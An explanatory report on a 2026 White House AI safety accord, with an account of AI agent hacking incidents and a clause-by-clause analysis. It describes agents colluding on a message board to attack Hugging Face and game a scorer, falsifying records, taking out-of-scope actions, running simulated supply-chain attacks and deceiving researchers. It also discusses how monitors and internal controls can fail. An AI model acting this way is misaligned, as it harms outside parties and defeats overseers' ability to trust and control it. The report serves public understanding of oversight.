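# The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026

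## What was signed at the White House on 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment by six American technology companies on how they will check their most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on Tuesday 29 September 2026. The one-page text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that verifies that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from all the others.

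The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It came as the administration faced pressure to act on AI safety, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI systems had hacked into other companies' computers. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the administration's new official name for AI, which Trump imposed on federal agencies by a separate order the same day. The title does not mean that the signatories have built, or think they have built, machines that surpass people.

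### The basic terms

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. A company first trains the model by adjusting it on huge amounts of data and practice tasks until it performs well, and then deploys it, or puts it to use. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so it can lose that status within months as more capable models appear.

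An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human direction. Asked for help with a faulty program, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if it fails, whereas a chatbot writes an explanation of how to repair it. Agents worry security people more than chatbots do because an agent with a network connection can break into a computer itself, while a chatbot can at worst explain how.

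Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, while capability is what the model is able to do. Suppose a developer tells a very capable agent to score well on a test, and the agent searches somebody else's server for the answer key. The agent is poorly aligned, even if it has no malice. The Accord's internal controls are meant to track both alignment and capability.

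The terms "evaluation" and "audit" are also easy to confuse. Evaluation usually means testing the model, for example by putting an agent in a simulated company network and watching whether it attacks machines it isn't supposed to touch. An audit examines the company, including whether its monitoring software was running during that test, who received the alert, and whether anyone fixed the problem afterwards. The Accord's third layer allows for either an "auditor or evaluator", but the job it describes, finding out whether the controls work as intended, is closer to an audit.

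### The day in order

On the morning of 29 September, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, and promised not to "stifle" AI, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). He signed an executive order about the website at that event, bringing the day's AI-related orders to two, besides the Accord.

Lunch with the technology executives followed at the White House. The most detailed account is a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended, as did House Speaker Mike Johnson and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs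 more data centers* (2026) also lists Elon Musk. Reuters does not, though its list is not meant to be complete. Newsweek placed the signing in the East Room, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting.

The lunch was supposed to be private, but Trump walked out with Johnson and the chief executives to the White House driveway, where presidents rarely hold press events. He took questions on AI safety and other subjects for about half an hour while the executives stood in a row behind him. He had already described the Accord as "morally binding" when he published it on Truth Social, his social network. The White House posted the renaming order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on its website at 5:17 p.m. Washington time.

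OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. The company's president, Brockman, signed on its behalf. Altman was giving the keynote that day at DevDay, the company's conference for software developers, where OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products that let AI work more independently. Partway through the speech, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Since the document has no legal force, it is hard to see what difference Altman's signature would have made.

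### Who signed, and how many pages

| Company | Signatory | Position | The company's main business in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive | Gemini models |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Claude models |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive | Its own models, used in Facebook and Instagram |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | President | GPT models and ChatGPT |
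| xAI | Elon Musk | Founder | Grok models |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Chief executive | Chips for training and running models |

Press reports disagree on several details, but most of the disagreements are only apparent. Basu and Reuters describe a one-page document, while Mascellino describes a two-page one. The commitments take up one page and the signatures are on a second, so both descriptions are right.

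The signatories can also be counted as either six or seven. The signature page carries seven names because Trump signed alongside the six companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) also gives six. AMD's Lisa Su attended the lunch, which may add to the confusion, but AMD is not a signatory.

Sources differ most on the name of Musk's company. Basu and Mascellino write "xAI", TechSpot refers to "SpaceX's Elon Musk", and others use "SpaceXAI". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, so all three names refer to one signatory, the developer of the Grok models. "xAI" is the clearest name because the commitment concerns AI models.

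### What Trump and the executives told reporters

Trump's comparison of the Accord to a constitution has stuck. Explaining to reporters what the companies had agreed among themselves, he said, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way." He stressed that "the biggest people in the world", himself included, had signed it, and called the result "a form of protection". The comparison is generous, because a constitution sets up offices, gives them powers and usually provides a way to settle disputes about them. The Accord sets up no public body, and its four layers sit inside the companies or under contract to them.

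The second phrase, "morally binding", is more exact because it amounts to an admission that the document is not legally binding. Trump used it with reporters while arguing that AI firms should police themselves, and Mascellino notes that he had pushed back on calls for new safety rules. TechSpot found no mention in the document of consequences for a company that breaks its word. Basu quotes Trump praising "tremendous self-policing" and finding "a lot of commonality" among the technology leaders, although their industry had been quarrelling in public over safety.

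Vice President JD Vance also spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them that day, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The executives' remarks varied more. Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward to speak, and Zuckerberg gave a fair short summary of the mechanism, saying that the companies would build "robust internal controls" and that auditors would check them and report to the boards. He said the aim was to assure the American public that the technology was trustworthy. Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Amodei and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, both praised the one-page text but clearly expected different things to follow it. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down frontier development, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks seemed to regard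 the job as finished, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership.

Trump also suggested a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, which is not part of the Accord. Reuters reported that he was considering the board, while TechSpot reported that it would be created. Trump named no members. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear whether this is the board he had suggested earlier.

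Trump also spent part of his time with reporters defending data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Communities across the country were objecting to them because of electricity demand and utility costs, which was awkward for Republicans five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. Trump promised that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". He said the only reason to oppose a data center was a wish to "end up being backwards and poor". He used the appearance both to reassure people about AI and to defend building more of it, and the Accord helped him do both.

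### The order that renamed artificial intelligence

The other document signed that afternoon was an executive order in which Trump told federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as 14434.

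Trump had proposed the name about a week earlier in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, and about 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Stanciuc reports that officials also argued, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, that "artificial intelligence" implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The term dates back to a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

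One difficulty with the new name is that "super intelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the order. Researchers generally use it for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work, and much of the debate about AI risk is about whether anyone should build one.

The order instead defines "Super Intelligence" using the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition, which appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, is roughly a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, and so influence real or virtual environments. A program that sorts loan applications or an email filter could qualify. The federal term therefore covers some very ordinary software, even though the order's justification refers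 to improving capabilities that represent "a new era".

The legal effect is small. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, describes the immediate change as linguistic. The order applies to nonstatutory documents (those that are not themselves laws), and only as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Dickey expects some confusion, because companies will see "SI" in federal agency documents while statutes, state laws and their own contracts still use "AI".

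Trump wants Congress to remove that mismatch by writing the new term into law. The order gives Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation. The draft must address a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and possible changes to mentions of AI in existing statutes. Kratsios must also address any further executive action that may be appropriate.

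None of this imposes a safety duty on anyone. The order's instructions are for federal agencies and concern vocabulary, so an AI company could have released an untested model the next morning without violating the order.

The order and the Accord are separate documents, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, makes clear, though they are easy to confuse because they share a date, a name and a publisher. The order has formal authority over the agencies but contains nothing on safety for AI companies. The safety commitments are all in the Accord, which depends on the signatories keeping their word. Stanciuc's report treats the two pages that Trump posted, including the signatures, as part of the order. That reading would make the four layers of checks part of a formal presidential directive and give the Accord more weight than it has.

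## The AI agent incidents and calls to slow down that came before

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls to restrict the technology. By the White House lunch ten weeks later, several of the companies represented there had admitted similar incidents, the head of one had asked the industry to slow down, and OpenAI had canceled its next model.

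### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI did. In mid-July it announced that it had detected and contained an intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, guessed from the agent's sophistication that it came from a leading AI lab. "Turns out it did!" he said in a statement carried by Newsday. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI had been notified.

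The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards, which is common in this kind of test because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They published on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its own findings.

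On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat and found a shared internal system where they could leave messages for one another. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended.

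The agents were surprisingly well organized. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the others could learn from the results. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

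According to METR, hundreds of agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had little need to steal answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check into the test.

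That looks more like an obsessive attempt to score well than an attempt to escape, which is somewhat reassuring. Two other findings are less reassuring. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task, so confusion about the rules cannot fully explain their behavior. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the record of what they did. All of the tampering was minor, but companies that use these records to monitor their agents need them to be accurate.

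METR's numbers deserve more confidence than its account of the agents' motives. The counts come fairly directly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, while the account of motives is an interpretation of what agents wrote. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their work mostly covered a single week in July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reports that no redaction important to the conclusions went undisclosed. METR received free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, but no other payment.

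An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June, according to CyberScoop's summary of the company's report, but OpenAI let the run continue. It took the affected internal service offline only after the service failed on 4 July, then resumed its evaluations on 7 July. On paper, the Accord's second layer addresses this failure to act on a warning in time, by having an internal team check whether someone has fixed the problem.

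Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Its subtitle calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

### August: more companies, and a government tester

Other incidents soon made it hard to treat the break-in as one company's accident. On 4 August, two outside testing organizations disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to compromise other people's systems during their tests and had sometimes succeeded (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). One of the organizations was the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

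The institute had run a single cybersecurity problem 122 times across several models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most notable case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute's security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first incident.

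The institute said the targets were "real people and organisations" but that it knew of no real-world harm (Out-Law News, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). The tally of 17 to two, which looks bad for Anthropic, is a weak basis for ranking the two companies because it counts actions, and a single run could produce several. It is still evidence against the idea that only OpenAI's models behave this way.

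OpenAI (2026) responded the same day with a statement on outside cyber evaluations. The company pointed to the testers' configurations and controls, combined with the growing capabilities of recent models. It added that tests with lowered safeguards do not show how models ordinarily behave in public products. That is a fair point about the risk to ordinary users, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the incidents. Lowered safeguards help explain why nothing stopped the agents, and perhaps why they were so ready to hack at all, but nobody had asked them to target outsiders.

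Anthropic also investigated its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed incidents in them. The British institute later cited Anthropic's investigation in a list of recent incidents in which models carried out unauthorized cyber activity when their only instruction was to complete an evaluation. The list also includes a Meta model that hacked another company during testing, which the technology news site The Information reported in early August. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted to incidents, according to *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (Greenbaum, 2026). Those are four of the six companies that signed the Accord.

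On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks.

### Amodei's essay

Five days later, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published the best-known call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote.

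He gave two reasons. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Left unchecked, it could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei conceded that it had hurt nobody and cost little, but he was alarmed by the prospect of that degree of misalignment combined with the abilities he expected to arrive soon. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry, not a firm forecast, and it depends heavily on his first claim, about the speed of progress. If capabilities grow more slowly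 than he thinks, companies will have longer to fix the misalignment. He also rejected the view that the incident was one company's failure, and urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them.

In his essay, Amodei tries to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thought the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

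"Pacing", as he uses the word, does not mean halting training. It means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and letting outsiders confirm that the work is done. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and look at how it trains its models as well as at the finished product.
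2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of them. The Accord's outside auditor has something in common with that step. The other two steps concern the speed of development, which none of the Accord's four layers addresses. That partly explains why Amodei told reporters on 29 September that the document was only "a start". In November he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

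### Who agreed, and what Anthropic stood to gain

Within days, the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. OpenAI has also said that it supports the industry's calls for a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Such approval is easy to give. The steps that would slow development require several companies to act together, and a company can sincerely favor a joint slowdown while racing ahead until one exists.

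In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply to Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom and thought regulation was the way to change those incentives. But he disagreed about who should be in charge. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, since it was beating OpenAI, had managed two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public while promoting a $30 trillion market.

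This objection is serious because an industry-wide slowdown tends to favor whoever is ahead when it starts. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But self-interest does not make the argument wrong, and the one step Anthropic took alone exposes its practices to outside scrutiny before its rivals face any. Karpf's question about who decides would remain even if the essay were entirely sincere.

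Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells them shares, also contains warnings about the risks of AI. These are weaker evidence of what its executives believe than Amodei's essay, which he was not obliged to write. American law requires companies to disclose important risks to investors, and shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out, so lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many.

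### The UN panel's two explanations

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment of the Hugging Face incident. The Assembly had set up the panel of 40 experts the year before. Researchers had long held that people could lose control of an AI system if its goal was misaligned, it was capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing around it prevented it from doing so. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the three conditions had met that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

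The panel offered two interpretations of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

METR's investigation contains evidence for both explanations, poor security and training. A competent security department could correct the impossible tasks, the shared system that let supposedly isolated agents talk, and the alert that did not stop the run. But agents also recognized a target as out of bounds and attacked it anyway, which is a different sort of problem. If the trouble is mostly poor security, better monitoring and honest auditors should help a great deal, and the Accord's layers address roughly the right problem. If it lies in the training, monitoring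 will get harder as agents become better at understanding the safeguards and planning around them. The panel left open whether safeguards designed today will still work then.

It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty about this risk as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) called the panel's independence into question by reporting its close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The brief is hard on OpenAI, which would be unexpected from a panel protecting OpenAI's backers, but it gave Anthropic's backers less reason to object.

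### Agents on government websites

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial markets regulator, and with data from the Census Bureau. According to Huamani and Burke, the company found that the agents had accessed only public information, and saw no sign that they had used SEC credentials, reached accounts or changed anything. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it.

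The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unauthorized activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

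Headlines about agents going rogue on government sites did not distinguish between these cases. Reading public pages at the SEC is much less serious than breaking into Hugging Face, and the one reported attempt to hack a federal site failed. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report, and Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. The damage was slight, but some of the new information came from outsiders who found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and took them to OpenAI two months after the company's first disclosure.

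### The British simulations

On Monday 28 September, the day before the signing, the AI Security Institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. After its experience in July, the institute used a setup from which nothing could escape. Other AI models simulated every website, software project and person the agent dealt with. The institute also turned off the model's cyber classifiers, separate filters meant to block unauthorized activity, to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

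In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra was instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In 29.2% of runs, it carried out a full supply-chain attack on a simulated project outside the scope of the task. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though on a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

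The institute took the ten scenarios most likely to produce the behavior and stated more plainly that anything not on the list was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Ambiguous instructions were therefore part of the problem, but the remaining rate was still higher than would be expected of a person explicitly told to leave other people's systems alone.

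Astra also often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as permission, even after noting that no human had written the reply. Constantin lists Astra's justifications: the attack would do no harm, no rule forbade it, or no other route remained.

The test is good evidence of how the two models compare when they face similar scenarios with their filters off. The newer one attacked more than four times as often. The test cannot show how often Astra would attack anything in ordinary use, because the institute chose the scenarios and customers have the classifiers switched on. It also did not measure how well those classifiers work. The institute's main caveat is that Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently because of it. That could have raised the figure if Astra treated the exercise as a game, or lowered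 it if Astra behaved better in response. The whole result is harder to dismiss as play-acting because agents did much the same to real targets in July.

### A canceled model and an ignored warning

By that night, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. The company had expected to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, able to do more complex work with less human help. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Journal the model fell short of the company's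 standards.

OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said more mildly that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development while it strengthened research and testing. Either way, no law required this costly restraint, and it is the best evidence from before the signing that a company's internal checks can stop a product.

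During Altman's keynote the next day, however, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told the Times that the company added no security measures. The Straits Times ran the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

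A fuller Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, reports employees as saying that many day-to-day security decisions fell to Brockman and the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, while Altman was not deeply involved. Brockman signed the Accord for OpenAI. The summary also includes Pusateri's response that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and needs to improve faster.

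The Times had seen the emails, so the warning and the reply are well documented. It is less clear that heeding the warning would have prevented the attack. By late June OpenAI did have a monitoring tool that caught suspicious activity, and the run continued anyway. More monitoring might only have produced more alerts for busy people to dismiss. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus expressed no such doubts. He called for new management and predicted that the headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI. Lawsuits followed that autumn.

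### The White House before the lunch

In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal officials to spend up to a month vetting the most advanced models for national security risks before release. OpenAI released its next models widely only after weeks of talks with officials. In late July, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, Altman was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

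An Associated Press report of 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, described the September warnings as running into "political intransigence". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) carried the report under a headline adding that Trump and Congress were "not rushing to act". Within days of the UN panel's brief, Trump told the General Assembly that the technology needed a better name.

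The June framework would not have caught most of that summer's incidents. Officials vet a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face agents did their damage during OpenAI's own testing, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that had not been released. Catching them would have required an earlier check inside the company.

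## The Accord's text and its four layers, clause by clause

The Accord opens with a statement about who is responsible for safety. The four layers follow, starting with a check inside the company while a model is still in training and extending outwards from there. Then come a promise to hold regular meetings and a sentence about possible legislation. Because the text is so short, single words matter more than they would in a statute, where a definition elsewhere can clarify a vague phrase.

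### The opening sentence and the word "should"

The signatories begin by stating their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", to earn the confidence of its customers and the public. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes this sentence and long extracts from the layers. Under the words "its own", each company answers for its own models, and none accepts responsibility for how fast the industry as a whole is moving, which was Amodei's main worry.

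Mascellino reports that under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" put four layers of controls and audits in place. Some press coverage used stronger wording. The Free Press Journal article, from the Indian news agency ANI, says that companies "must" act and that the document "mandates" the layers, but those are the reporter's words.

In a contract or treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" recommends something. The International Organization for Standardization likewise uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice. A 1997 convention among internet engineers lets someone depart from a "should" for a good reason, as long as they have weighed the consequences. The distinction held up the Paris climate agreement on the last day of negotiations in 2015. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide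 cuts in emissions. American negotiators feared that a new legal duty would need the Senate's approval, and they got the word changed to "should".

The Accord is still more than a recommendation. Near the end, the signatories say that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, and that they commit to them regardless. So the "should" sentence describes what any frontier company ought to do, and the later one commits six of them to doing it. The commitment is slightly unclear, because a company could claim the leeway that "should" usually carries and, for example, skip the outside evaluation of a model it considers low-risk. "Shall" would have left much less room for that argument, whether or not either word is legally binding.

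Nvidia is a chipmaker, so the same sentence doesn't fit it well. It also trains its own models, but if none of them counts as a frontier model, it has little to do under the layers.

### Internal controls

Each company's first task is to set up "robust internal controls", according to the text quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The controls have to track what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both while the company trains it and once it is in use. The people who build and run the models would do most of this work.

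The page names three areas of risk. Cybersecurity here means a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Biosecurity concerns help with making or spreading dangerous germs, and chemical threats concern the same kind of help with nerve agents and other poisons. Companies usually test for these capabilities, for instance by comparing how far novices get on a laboratory problem with and without the model. Monitoring alignment instead involves reading what agents did, and often their chains of thought, for signs that they deceived someone or ignored an instruction.

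The phrase "areas like" makes the list open-ended, so a company can include or omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which safety policies often group with biological and chemical weapons. The larger gap is AI's growing role in building its own successors, which was half of Amodei's case for slowing down. There was precedent for including it, since OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked AI self-improvement alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks.

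The Accord also makes a weaker commitment on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity than on hacking. Companies promise to "monitor" capabilities in those three areas, but to "ensure" that no model of theirs will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a literal reading, a company that carefully measured a model's growing skill with pathogens would have kept this part of its promise whatever it did next. The other layers require somebody to fix "issues", but it isn't clear that a dangerous capability counts as one, since it may simply come with being very good at biology.

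The hacking clause is firmer because it names a result, and it is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. Mascellino links it to disclosures by three of the signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other people's systems without authorization. A company's lawyer could still argue that the company promised controls aimed at preventing hacking, not a guarantee that none will happen.

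"Unintended" is a strange word to rely on, because the text doesn't say whose intentions count. The natural reading is that the developer's do. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends instead on whether access was authorized, which is largely up to the computer's owner. The two tests usually agree, but they give different results if a developer deliberately sends agents to collect data from sites whose owners object, because the developer intends that access.

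The timing of the controls is a smaller problem. They apply "during training and deployment", but the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. A sensible reader would count evaluation as part of training, because companies test models repeatedly while building them. A model that a company never releases but lets its own engineers use every day is harder to classify. Many AI researchers call that internal deployment, but a company could reasonably say that deployment means release to customers.

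### The internal review team

The next promise is to "empower an internal team" that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that people fix any problems. This team examines the company's staff and software more than it examines the model. It might set off a fake alert at three in the morning to see whether anyone responds, or trace what happened to each of fifty old alerts.

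"Empower" is a stronger verb than "appoint" and implies that the team can demand records and get repairs done. The clause does not specify who the team reports to, how often it checks, whether it can halt a run, or whether its members can also work on the controls they are checking. The signatories wrote "independent" into the clauses on the external evaluator and the board committee but not into this one, so three people who report to the executive in charge of the launch date would satisfy the wording.

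The phrase "operating as intended" can be read in two ways. Auditors separate the design of a control from its operation, because a badly designed control can operate perfectly. Suppose a company designs a monitor to flag an agent only when it contacts an address on a list of known criminal servers. If an agent attacks a hospital, which is not on the list, the monitor raises no flag. On a narrow reading, the review team could report that the monitor operated as intended, because it worked as designed. On a broader reading, it did not, because it was intended to catch attacks and missed one. The broader reading fits the document's purpose better.

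### The external evaluator

Companies should also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The overlap with the internal team is deliberate, since it provides a second opinion from people whose careers don't depend on the company. Unlike the internal team, the evaluator doesn't have to see that problems get fixed.

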